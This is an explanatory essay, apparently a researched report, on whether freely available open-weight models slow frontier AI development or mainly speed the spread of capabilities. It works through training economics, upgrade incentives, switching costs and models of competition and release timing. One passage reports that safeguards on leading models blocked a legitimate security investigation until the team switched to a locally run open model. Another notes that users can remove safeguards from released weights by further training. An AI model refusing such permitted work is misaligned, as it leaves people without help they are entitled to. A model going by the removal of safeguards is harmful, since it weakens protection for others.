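# Do freely available local language models slow frontier AI development, or only spread capabilities faster?

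## What are local models, and what exactly is in dispute?

A local model is a language model that people run on computers they own or control, rather than through the paid service of the company that built it. People can do this with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers set during training. The companies behind the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, generally keep their best models closed, meaning that they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models.

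Since 2023, people have disagreed about how free models affect the pace of AI. In July 2026 Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) explains the reasoning that if a free rival soon matches every leading model, nobody has much reason to pay for the next one. Critics replied that putting capable AI into more hands is itself a form of acceleration. The two sides are partly talking about different speeds. The speed of the frontier is how fast the best model in existence improves, and the speed of diffusion is how fast other people, firms and states get hold of abilities that already exist.

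### Weights, training and inference

A language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights then hold much of what the model has learned. Running the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference, requires the weights, the architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine) and a computer with enough memory, but not the training text.

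Training a language model costs far more than using it to answer a question. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history from a software consultancy, gives training estimates of about $4 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, $79 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $490 million for Grok 4 in 2025. Each figure covers a single training run, so total research costs are higher. A single answer costs very little. Sellers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Kimi K3, the very large open-weight model it launched in July 2026.

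Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* treats research and training as a fixed cost, which stays the same however much the model earns, and inference as a running cost that rises with sales. Suppose training costs F and each unit of service costs c to run. Then the average cost of q units is F/q + c. A firm that trained its own model has to charge more than c on average to recover F, but a firm that downloaded somebody else's model has no F to recover and can survive on a price slightly above c.

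Small price cuts therefore greatly reduce the money available for training. A laboratory that spends 50 cents on inference for every dollar of sales, the ratio in Stratechery's example, has 50 cents left for research. If competition forces it to cut its price by a fifth and it sells the same amount, it collects 80 cents, still spends 50, and has 30 left, so a 20% price cut reduces its contribution to research by 40%. The laboratory will keep selling at the lower price because it has already paid for the existing model, but it may be less willing to pay for the next one.

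Somebody still has to pay c to use an open model, and c may be no lower than for a closed one. Kimi K3's price per token is well below the $5 and $30 that OpenAI charges for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 reportedly uses many more tokens to reach an answer, which in Stratechery's view cancels the advantage. The relevant comparison for a buyer is therefore the cost of a finished task, not the list price.

### Local, hosted and fully open

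"Local" describes where a model runs, and "open source" describes how much its developer published, though people often use both terms interchangeably with "open". An open model is not local when a cloud provider runs it and sells its output by the token, much as a closed laboratory would, even though the published weights are the same.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far hosted and local use can differ. Anyone may download its weights, but few can run them, because they take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory. On the day of the release, seven providers were selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate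 agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, so the developer of an open-weight model can keep some control over the firms that sell it. Meta's smaller Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters according to Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

In practice, the options differ in how much control the customer has. A host can raise its price, drop a model or turn a customer away, but the customer can look for another host with the same weights. A closed model may have no substitute. Scott Logic recounts that three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government gave the company 90 minutes to restrict access, and Anthropic took the model offline. Nobody else can withdraw or quietly alter a copy on the user's own machine, or charge for each token, although the user still pays for hardware and electricity.

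Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, benefited from this independence in July 2026 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. The safeguards on leading US models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The security team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on more than 17,000 log entries. Running it in-house also kept the attackers' data and stolen credentials inside the company, according to Stratechery.

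The same independence makes a release permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can remove built-in safeguards through further training. Licences still legally bind users, but enforcement is weak.

A fully open-source model includes much more than weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Very few well-known models meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required information about its data, though a public consortium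 in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code. The missing material may not matter to a buyer who only wants answers, but it matters to a rival developer, who can use and adapt a model with the weights alone but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

Hosted, local and fully open models all compete with closed ones, and OpenAI can lose a sale to a cheap hosted model as easily as to a local one. The argument about profits therefore applies to open-weight models in general, although only local use involves no seller at all.

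### From Llama to Kimi K3

OpenAI published its first GPT model openly in 2018, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed. The present open-weight field began with Meta's Llama. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 for approved researchers only, the weights leaked on 3 March, and on 18 July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which, according to Scott Logic, matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests at roughly a thirtieth of the price. The chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether frontier AI would keep needing so much capital. Much larger Chinese models followed in mid-2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Developers in blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading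 US model for coding web pages and interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). By September, open models were about four months behind closed ones, according to Mozilla.

### The slowing argument

The case that open models slow the frontier is a chain of four claims:

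1. Buyers move work from closed models to open ones.
2. Frontier laboratories, the firms that train the most capable models, therefore earn less.
3. Because they earn less, or expect to, they spend less on training.
4. Because they spend less on training, the frontier advances more slowly.

Companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But premium developers' earnings could fall even if few customers switched. Patience points out that open models can set the price without winning market share, since a customer with a credible alternative can bargain.

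In an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted, Ball wrote that a frontier model has only a few months after release before it falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. A laboratory has to recover most of its fixed cost in that time. If a comparable free model arrives sooner, the laboratory has less time to do so.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter essay on the release, describes two ways that lower earnings reduce training budgets. The laboratories have less profit to reinvest, and investors who expect lower long-run profits put in less at the next funding round. According to the essay, neither effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the most valuable companies. Ball goes further and describes a possible end state in which only governments pay for frontier models.

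Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the funding route in an email to the board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) reproduced after it came out in court. He proposed a free model, about as capable as GPT-3, that would run on consumer hardware, partly because it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". A free model destroys the income from matching its capabilities, which hurts followers first, but has less effect on the income from surpassing them. Whether it also hurts the leader depends on how soon the next free model arrives.

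Ball has an interest in the matter because open models compete with Ball's employer, although the employer later signed an open letter defending them (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). But in the Interconnects essay, a developer of open models who welcomes their spread agrees with Ball about the economics. Two years earlier, jessicata had reached a similar conclusion from a simple model of what customers will pay, in a post on the forum LessWrong (2024, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*).

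This argument could fail at any step. Stratechery disputes the claim about earnings, arguing that demand for the best models exceeds the computing power available to serve them, so the leaders can charge high prices for now and make up for lower prices with higher volume once supply catches up. The last step is also weak, because progress doesn't depend only on money. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. If laboratories can copy such methods from one another's publications, a smaller budget need not slow the frontier proportionally. Even if every step holds, each may pass on only part of the effect, so a large loss of customers could delay progress only slightly.

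### The opposing claims

Those who reject the word "decelerationist" usually have one of several things in mind, and not all of them contradict the chain.

The most common reply is that freely available models widen access, which could be true even if the frontier slows. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued against Ball that the slowdown appears only if one looks just at the pace of model development. Chizhik also points to public agencies, mid-sized businesses, research institutes and countries without their own laboratory, which frontier contracts never reached. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. In such a case, publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on machines they have already bought, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American.

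Open models can also help developers catch up, because a strong one can serve as a starting point or a teacher model for their own. The US start-up Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models for an early stage of training its first open-weight release, according to Stratechery. A commenter on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* applied the point to governments. One that thinks it is hopelessly behind may spend its money elsewhere, but it may decide the race is worth entering if its researchers have a near-frontier model to learn from. Catching up brings more competitors close to the frontier but doesn't by itself move the frontier, although a well-funded newcomer might go on to do so.

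The claim that leading developers work faster when a rival is close behind does contradict the chain. Another commenter imagined a developer who would prefer progress to slow down but also wants to have the best open model, and so releases its next model sooner when a rival releases a great one. A third doubted that founders respond to poor profit prospects at all, at least for a good while, because people who start such companies tend to believe they will be the exception. Scott Logic's history of 2023 and 2024 also has leaders responding to a close rival, with frontier laboratories building larger models in answer to Llama. The sequence is right, but the cause is uncertain, because those laboratories were also competing with one another and had good reason to expect larger models to work better whatever Meta did.

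### Two speeds, four outcomes

Slowing the frontier and spreading capabilities sound like rival answers to one question. They are answers to two questions, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Capabilities spread faster | Capabilities spread no faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier advances more slowly** | Free models cut the income that pays for training and put existing abilities in more hands. This is the position of Interconnects. | Laboratories lose income, but closed services would have reached users about as quickly. This is close to Ball's position as Chizhik reports it. |
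| **Frontier advances no more slowly** | Laboratories keep enough income, or competition spurs them on, while others gain cheap access. Stratechery leans this way. | Open models make little difference, because few buyers use them or because closed rivals would have cut prices anyway. |

Ball's place in the table reflects Chizhik's fuller account, in which Ball holds that open models are about as good as closed ones at getting AI adopted, but slow its development. Chilson and Ball could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether progress means faster adoption or faster development.

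"Slower" and "faster" here are relative to what would have happened if the same weights had stayed private. Frontier AI could be advancing quickly but still more slowly than it would have otherwise, so rapid progress alone does not refute the argument that open models slow it. The comparison also depends on what would have replaced the open models. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed but sold it cheaply, it would still have put pressure on American prices. The Interconnects essay predicts that many of the effects would be intermediate in that case. Some of the good and bad effects that people attribute to openness come from competition, whether the models are open or closed.

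When an ability becomes widely available depends on both speeds, that is, on how soon the frontier reaches it and how long others then wait to get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open models cut that wait from twelve months to four. If they also hold the frontier back by six months, others still get the ability two months sooner. If they hold it back by ten, others get it two months later. Open models could therefore bring today's abilities to more people right away and still delay their access to later ones.

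## Why would free models make it less profitable to train better ones?

A good free model lowers the price a laboratory can charge for a better one. That alone doesn't make the laboratory less willing to train its next model, because the decision depends on how much income the new model would add, and that amount can stay the same even if total income falls. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* (jessicata, 7 May 2024), a reply to the common claim that open models feed an AI race, works out when a free model also reduces the added income.

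### What a customer will pay

Let f(x) be the value, in dollars a day, that a customer gets from a model that cost x to train. The developer spends efficiently, so a costlier model is a better one. If the best free model cost x, every customer already has f(x) for nothing. A closed model that cost more, y, gives them f(y), and they will pay at most the difference. With n identical customers, a single seller and a period of m days, the seller can earn up to

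nm(f(y) − f(x)).

Any improvement in the free model raises f(x) and lowers this figure. This is the only effect on a firm that has no model yet and is deciding whether to train one.

A laboratory that already sells a model of cost y has a different choice. If it upgrades to a model of cost z, it earns nm(f(z) − f(x)). If it keeps the old one, it earns nm(f(y) − f(x)). The gain from upgrading is the first amount minus the second:

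nm(f(z) − f(y)).

The free model has dropped out of the formula, because it takes the same amount off the revenue of both closed models.

This cancellation happens only while the free model is worse than the closed model already on sale. Suppose the free model improves to x′, somewhere between y and z. Nobody will now pay for the old closed model, so its revenue is zero and can't fall further. The laboratory would earn nm(f(z) − f(x′)) from the upgrade, all of it gain because it has no other income to lose. This gain is smaller than before, because f(x′) is greater than f(y), and it falls to zero once the free model is as good as z.

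jessicata concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it alone, and finds this unsurprising. Intellectual property laws exist to reward people for producing such things, and free alternatives reduce the reward.

### A million customers for a year

Suppose a laboratory has a million customers and looks 365 days ahead. Its current model is worth $1.50 a day to each of them, and its next one would be worth $1.80 and cost $100 million to train.

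| Daily value of the free model | Revenue from the current model | Revenue from the next model | Gain from upgrading | Gain minus training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $182.5 million | $292 million | $109.5 million | $9.5 million |
| $1.30 | $73 million | $182.5 million | $109.5 million | $9.5 million |
| $1.60 | $0 | $73 million | $73 million | −$27 million |

When the free model's value rises from $1.00 to $1.30, the laboratory loses more than half the income from its current model, but the upgrade is worth as much as before. When the free model's value reaches $1.60, the upgrade is no longer profitable.

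The free model may also become worth $1.60 partway through the year. If that happens after k days, the upgrade adds $300,000 a day until then and $200,000 a day afterwards, so it recovers its cost only if k is at least 270. The laboratory has to decide before it knows the date, and the prospect of a release can be enough to stop it. If it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that a $1.60 model will be available from the first day, and otherwise expects no overtaking, the average gain falls below the upgrade's $100 million cost.

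A free model might even match the new closed model, a case the post doesn't work through. The upgrade would then earn its extra $300,000 a day only until the match, and recovering $100 million at that rate takes 334 days. With the four-month lag that Mozilla reported for September, the upgrade would bring in about $36 million. This estimate illustrates Dean Ball's worry about how briefly a frontier model can earn money.

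The economic model also implies that a free model lowers the revenue from every upgrade better than itself by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of those upgrades is most profitable. A laboratory that still goes ahead therefore has no reason to train a smaller model than it had planned. A laboratory that drops an upgrade may return to it later. If better methods cut the cost from $100 million to $70 million, the upgrade becomes profitable again even against a free model worth $1.60, provided the free model hasn't improved in the meantime. In that case, the free model would only delay progress at the frontier.

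### Covering the whole bill

The post compares revenues but leaves out whether a laboratory can cover its total costs, which it must do to stay in business. Those costs include salaries, unsuccessful research and serving customers.

Suppose those other costs come to $150 million a year. With a free model worth $1.00, the laboratory makes $42 million if it upgrades and $32.5 million if it doesn't. With a free model worth $1.30, it loses $67.5 million if it upgrades and $77 million if it doesn't. Upgrading is better by $9.5 million in both cases, but with the better free model the laboratory may not survive long enough to upgrade.

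Investors can keep an unprofitable firm going if they expect profits later. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to the blog essay *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, but later released new frontier models. So whether a firm keeps training better models depends on the income it expects over several years, not one year's accounts. Money already spent on training should not affect the decision to train another model, though a firm that borrowed it still has to repay the lender.

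Newcomers are in a weaker position because they have no existing product whose losses cancel out of the comparison. A newcomer offering the $1.80 model against a free one worth $1.00 can earn $292 a year from each customer, and needs about 342,000 customers to recover $100 million. Against a free model worth $1.60, it earns $73 from each and needs nearly 1.4 million. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of firms' decisions to publish their models, has a similar result, in which small and large firms may both find it profitable to develop a new model when open ones are modest, but only larger firms are likely to find it profitable when open ones are good. This leaves fewer developers, which slows the frontier only if one of the missing firms would have advanced it.

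### Rivals, varied customers and running costs

The assumption of a single seller is false, as jessicata acknowledges. Two firms with equally good models would undercut each other until the price approached zero. According to the post, this doesn't happen because models are good at different things, so each kind can be treated as a small monopoly.

Where models do overlap, a closed rival can limit the leader's price just as a free model would. Suppose the leader's model is worth $1.80 to a buyer, a rival's closed model is worth $1.50, and the rival will sell for barely more than its running costs. The leader can then charge about 30 cents, whether the best free model is worth $1.00 or $1.30. The free model lowers the leader's price only once it is worth more than the rival's, so the single-seller version exaggerates how much free models reduce the leader's profit in a crowded market.

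*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform that sends nearly all of a user's queries to the cheapest provider that meets a quality standard. It proves that the winner's average profit per query converges to the gap between its own cost and that of the next cheapest qualified provider. In the paper's opening example, one provider charges 6 cents a token and has a cost of 1 cent, while another charges 7 cents and has a cost of 4. If both met the standard, the first provider's profit would fall from 5 cents a token to 3 on this platform. An open model that many companies can host is likely to keep a low-cost provider in the competition.

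The post assumes that customers are identical, and its conclusion about upgrades can be wrong if they differ. It mentions only that variation among customers lowers revenue, because a seller with one price can't charge each customer the most they would pay.

Suppose half a million customers do routine work, half a million do hard work, and everyone pays the same price. Customers with routine work would pay 50 cents a day for either the current closed model or the next one, since the upgrade doesn't help them. Those with hard work would pay 60 cents for the current model and $1.20 for the next. The current model earns the most at 50 cents, which everyone will pay, for a total of $500,000 a day. The next model earns the most at $1.20, which only customers with hard work will pay, for a total of $600,000, so the upgrade adds $100,000 a day.

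Now suppose the free model improves only at routine work, so that routine users would pay just 10 cents for a closed one. The current closed model's most profitable price becomes 60 cents, and it makes $300,000 a day. The next model still makes $600,000, so the upgrade now adds $300,000 a day, three times as much as before, even though the free model is still behind both closed ones for every customer. A free model that takes the easy work can therefore increase the incentive to train a model that is better at hard work. Charging the two groups separate prices would remove this effect. Laboratories do sell models at different prices, such as Anthropic's Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, but this separates customers only roughly.

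The number of customers isn't fixed either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, use of these models rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.19 trillion tokens a week. In the worked example, only 37% more customers would make the upgrade profitable against a free model worth $1.60. However, token use doesn't directly measure customers or profits, and use of closed models might have grown even faster without the open ones.

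The post leaves out the cost of running models on the grounds that it tends to be small relative to revenue. But OpenAI's was large in 2025. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts the company's inference costs that year at $8.4 billion and its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at 33%. This may not undermine the post's analysis, because somebody has to pay to run the free model too, and that raises what a customer will pay for the closed one by the same amount. If both models cost the same to run, the two costs cancel, so only a difference between them matters.

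Running costs don't always favour the open model. Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly four times the $640 it cost with Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored somewhat lower. Running costs also affect whether the upgrade is profitable. If the next model in the example cost 5 cents a day more per customer to run than the current one, the upgrade would add only $91 million and would not pay for itself, whatever the free model was worth.

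### What else ties customers to a closed model

In jessicata's model, two systems with the same training cost are worth the same to a customer, whether open or closed. Real customers also care about other things. A hospital or bank may need a supplier it can hold to a contract, and Taboga points out that a downloaded file comes without legal indemnity. Other buyers want to adapt a model to private data or keep it on their own machines, and will prefer open models even if they are somewhat less capable.

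A model also becomes more valuable to a firm as the firm gains experience with it. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an application developer whose cost of adapting the incumbent's model falls as people use the application. This gives the developer a reason to stay with the incumbent when a competing model arrives. The strength of that reason depends partly on how much of the developer's expertise would carry over to the new model.

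These factors add one term to the formula, s, which is the daily value of whatever ties a customer to the closed service apart from capability, minus whatever the customer would pay for the advantages of open weights. The seller can then charge f(y) − f(x) + s. If s is 20 cents and the free model is worth $1.60, the current closed model still sells for 10 cents and the next would sell for 40, so the upgrade is again worth the full $109.5 million. The free model would reduce that gain only if it were worth over 20 cents more than the current closed one. If customers instead prefer openness, and s is minus 20 cents, a free model worth only $1.40 cuts the gain to $73 million.

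Nobody has measured s directly, but some evidence suggests it was once large. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of their performance. Taboga thinks users paid the premium for reliability, integration and not having to migrate. They may also have been paying partly for the last 10% of performance, which could be worth a great deal on difficult work.

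### Making it easier to leave

If switching costs support profits, someone who wants less money to go into large training runs could try to remove those costs. A participant in an online discussion proposed this in 2024. The participant argued that OpenAI was losing money every year and needed new investment to keep training, and that investors would supply it only if they expected the company to charge more than its computing costs. OpenAI could do that if its models were uniquely good or if its customers found it troublesome to leave. The participant proposed making it easier to leave by writing free software libraries that hide the differences between suppliers, so that a programmer can replace one model with another.

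The proposer also imagined a wrapper, software between the customer and the models that picks the cheapest model able to pass the customer's own tests. It might try a cheap model first and use a stronger one only if the cheap one flagged the query as too hard. The best model could do few tasks that the second best couldn't, so a laboratory with a small lead would make little extra profit. The proposer admitted that easier switching might speed up commercial adoption a little.

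A critic replied that investors were backing OpenAI because they expected it to have better models in future, not because its customers would find it hard to switch. The critic estimated that making switching effortless would lower the company's valuation by less than 10%. Rivals already had a strong incentive to make switching easy, and Anthropic's programming interface closely resembled OpenAI's. The proposer answered that a company losing billions a year would eventually need money from investors who care about ordinary profits, and that it could lose funding if people generally came to believe that language models are a bad business.

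In the extended formula, easy switching directly weakens the incentive to upgrade only when a good alternative already exists. With a free model worth $1.30, cutting s from 20 cents to zero lowers the next model's revenue from $255.5 million to $182.5 million but leaves the gain from upgrading unchanged. The laboratory then trains less only if it can no longer cover its costs. With a free model worth $1.60, the same change reduces the gain from $109.5 million to $73 million.

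Programmers have since had commercial reasons to do what the proposal asked. *What Comes After Tokenmaxxing?*, a column for software developers, recommends designing applications so that developers can change suppliers or switch to an open-weight model. Its author sometimes builds even a first prototype to work with several suppliers. However, according to the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), switching can become harder overall even as token prices fall, because shared standards for connecting models to tools make it easier but stored memory and data held by the supplier make it harder.

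One such barrier is the cost of moving a long conversation to a new supplier. Suppliers keep a processed copy, or cache, of text a model has recently read and charge much less to read it again, but a new supplier has no such copy. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent the same conversation history to DeepSeek's service, which had it cached, and to Alibaba's Qwen, which didn't. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the request cost about 25 times as much at Qwen.

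That figure overstates the cost of switching suppliers permanently. A customer pays it only once per conversation, because the new supplier then has its own cached copy, and doesn't pay it when starting a new conversation. Lu and colleagues also found that Qwen charged 44% less to read the history than DeepSeek would have charged without a cache. The cost falls mainly on anyone who moves long conversations back and forth between suppliers, as a wrapper would if it passed work to a stronger model halfway through.

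### The same cancellation in spending on safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of investment, spending on safety training. This is extra training to reduce errors such as toxic replies or bad legal advice. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms do further safety training of their own before competing for customers.

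Bargaining gives the provider a share of what its model is worth to a firm over and above the firm's next best option. Stripped down, the provider's profit is

a(D + g(e)) − e,

where e is its spending on safety, g(e) is the value that spending creates for the firms, D is the model's remaining advantage over their next best option, and a reflects how much of the total value the provider captures. An open-weight model gives the firms a better alternative and lowers D, so fees fall. But D doesn't depend on e. Each extra dollar of safety spending brings in as much as it did before, and the provider spends the same amount.

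This is jessicata's second result with D in place of the free model's value. The condition for staying in business also carries over, because the provider takes part only if its profit is not negative, and a low enough D can make that profit negative without changing the best level of e. Tsoy also addresses the switching proposal indirectly. If several providers compete and firms can move between them without friction, prices fall until the providers earn nothing from serving clients and leave the market, which in effect returns to a single provider. On that reasoning, easier switching could lead to fewer laboratories without making the survivor invest less.

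The finding about investment is harder to transfer to frontier training. In Tsoy's analysis, safety spending rises in small steps, and data and training costs rise in proportion, whereas a laboratory commits a very large sum to a new model before it can sell anything. Tsoy also assumes that access to the model never gives one firm enough of an advantage to drive the others out. The open-weight model is no better than the provider's own model before the extra safety training, and it never improves. The analysis therefore leaves out the case where a free model overtakes a paid one and jessicata's gain from upgrading shrinks.

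## Could competition from free models make laboratories work faster?

Competition gives a firm more reason to improve its product when it reduces the firm's present profit more than it reduces the profit a better product would bring. Economists call this motive escaping competition. It is absent from jessicata's basic formula, where a free model that is still behind takes the same amount from the old closed model as from the new one. But it appears when customers differ, as in the earlier example with routine and hard work, where the free model took the routine work and tripled the value of the upgrade.

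### Escaping a close rival

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studies firms that improve their products one step at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories have equally good models and each earns $50 million a year because they don't compete hard on price. A laboratory that moved a step ahead would earn $100 million, so the step is worth $50 million. If competition increased, equally matched laboratories might earn only $10 million each and a leader $90 million. Laboratories would then earn less in either position, but the step would be worth $80 million.

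The same change discourages a laboratory that is a step behind. It earns nothing while it is behind, and one step would only bring it level, so the value of catching up falls from $50 million to $10 million. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

Competition also changes how many industries have level firms. When competition is mild, level firms have little reason to try to get ahead of one another, so many industries stay level and more competition mostly speeds up innovation. Once competition is strong, more industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, so further competition mostly slows innovation. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, forming an upside-down U.

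Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British firms in seventeen industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, and competition by profit margins, with lower margins indicating more competition. Innovation peaked where margins averaged about 5%. The curve kept its shape when they used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. It also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending, but that sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

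These are averages across industries, and a single firm could respond either way. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes a 2001 model by Aghion and co-authors in which falling behind can lead a firm to spend more on catching up, or discourage it from doing so because there is less left to win.

### A rival that never charges

This theory applies best when the leading laboratories are equally advanced and a free model mainly reduces the income they earn while they remain so. That is plausible for work that many models already do well. A laboratory that pulled clearly ahead could still charge for work that only its model could do.

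The theory's account of the follower fits less well. Competition discourages an ordinary follower because catching up would bring it little income. A developer that gives its model away wasn't counting on that income, so low prices need not discourage it, and a leader can't expect it to drop out.

A free model that catches up also shortens the time a laboratory profits from its lead. In the invented example, fiercer competition raised the value of a step from $50 million to $80 million a year, assuming the lead lasted all year. If a free model matched the leader after four months, the leader would collect only about $27 million, less than the $50 million the step was worth under mild competition.

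It is also unclear where AI laboratories would lie on the British curve. Their losses would put them far past the peak, where more competition reduces innovation, but those losses may come from heavy research spending rather than from competitors forcing prices down. The theory therefore shows only that free models could make laboratories work faster.

### When to release the next model

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea of a race directly to AI, using a model of customer demand estimated from sales on the OpenRouter marketplace. They start with three equal laboratories, each with 27% of the market. The remaining 19% goes to an alternative that stands for open-weight models, though in their data it also includes free tiers of paid models and many small models.

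If one laboratory moves ahead of the others by 0.3 standard deviations of capability, about three and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, its share rises from 27% to 46%. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14%. It would therefore average 30% by spending half its time in each position, compared with 27% by always staying level.

Profit is convex in capability, in other words, which means that each further improvement adds more than the last. If s is the laboratory's share, m its profit margin and θ the strength of customers' response to capability, profit is proportional to ms, and its second derivative with respect to capability is

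mθ²s(1 − s)(1 − 2s).

This is positive whenever s is below one half. A laboratory whose rivals keep pace with the frontier therefore prefers to jump ahead or fall back, and there is no stable outcome in which equal laboratories all invest at the same steady rate.

Zhang and colleagues then turn this into a game between two laboratories. Research advances at a fixed rate. Each month, each laboratory either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the research frontier or lets its current model age. They look for a pure equilibrium, in which each laboratory follows a definite plan and neither would gain by changing its plan alone. They compare this with what a cartel would choose to maximise the two laboratories' joint profit, and what a planner would choose if it also counted the benefit to customers. The table shows how many models each laboratory releases per year.

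| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Competing laboratories | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 1% to 3% | No pure equilibrium | 1.5 to 2 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

At costs between 1% and 3%, each laboratory's best reply to the other keeps changing, so the calculation never settles. Zhang and colleagues think real costs run from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent, so they could fall in this range. Where an equilibrium exists, the two laboratories release in different months and take turns in the lead. The planner's figures depend on how sensitive customers are to price. With a higher estimate of that sensitivity and a cost of 0.6%, the planner makes six releases a year instead of twelve, which is still more than the competing laboratories.

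In Zhang and colleagues' model, competition makes laboratories release more often than a cartel would, but that competition comes from another closed laboratory. The free alternative stays a fixed distance behind the research frontier. They don't solve the model again with a better alternative, but their demand formula suggests what effect one would have. They calculate that if open models narrowed the gap to the frontier by as much again as they did between early 2024 and May 2026, the free alternative's share would rise from 19% to 39%. Each of three equal laboratories would then have about 20%, and one that moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead would have 37%. Its lead would gain it 16 percentage points, compared with 19 when the free alternative is weaker.

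They also prove a general version of this result. If prices stay the same, a better rival model makes further capability less valuable to any firm with less than 68% of the market, whereas the escape-competition effect would make it more valuable. No model in their data had more than 47%.

A laboratory may feel more pressure to improve when open models are closer competitors. If every closed developer stopped improving its models while open ones continued, each would lose about 41% of its market share within a year, or about two thirds with the closer open models. But with the closer models, the laboratory also starts with a smaller share, and a given improvement wins it fewer customers.

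The game's fixed pace of research matters even more for the speed of the frontier, because it means competition cannot affect how quickly research advances. In the game, competition only gets models to customers about two weeks sooner, because a laboratory that releases six times a year sells a model that is on average one month behind its research, compared with a month and a half for one that releases four times a year.

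Release dates show signs of rivalry. Eight of the models in the data that were near the frontier at release came from Anthropic, and the median one followed a rival's release by one week. Other developers released 22 such models over roughly 116 weeks, so if the dates were unrelated, the median gap would be between three and four weeks. Eight releases are a small sample, but the short gap is consistent with laboratories responding to each other. A laboratory can respond within a week only if its model is nearly finished, so this is stronger evidence about when laboratories release models than about how fast they develop them.

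### Racing under a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how fast to develop AI. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A laboratory that chooses a larger share reaches the end of the period sooner but has less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three.

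A laboratory's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

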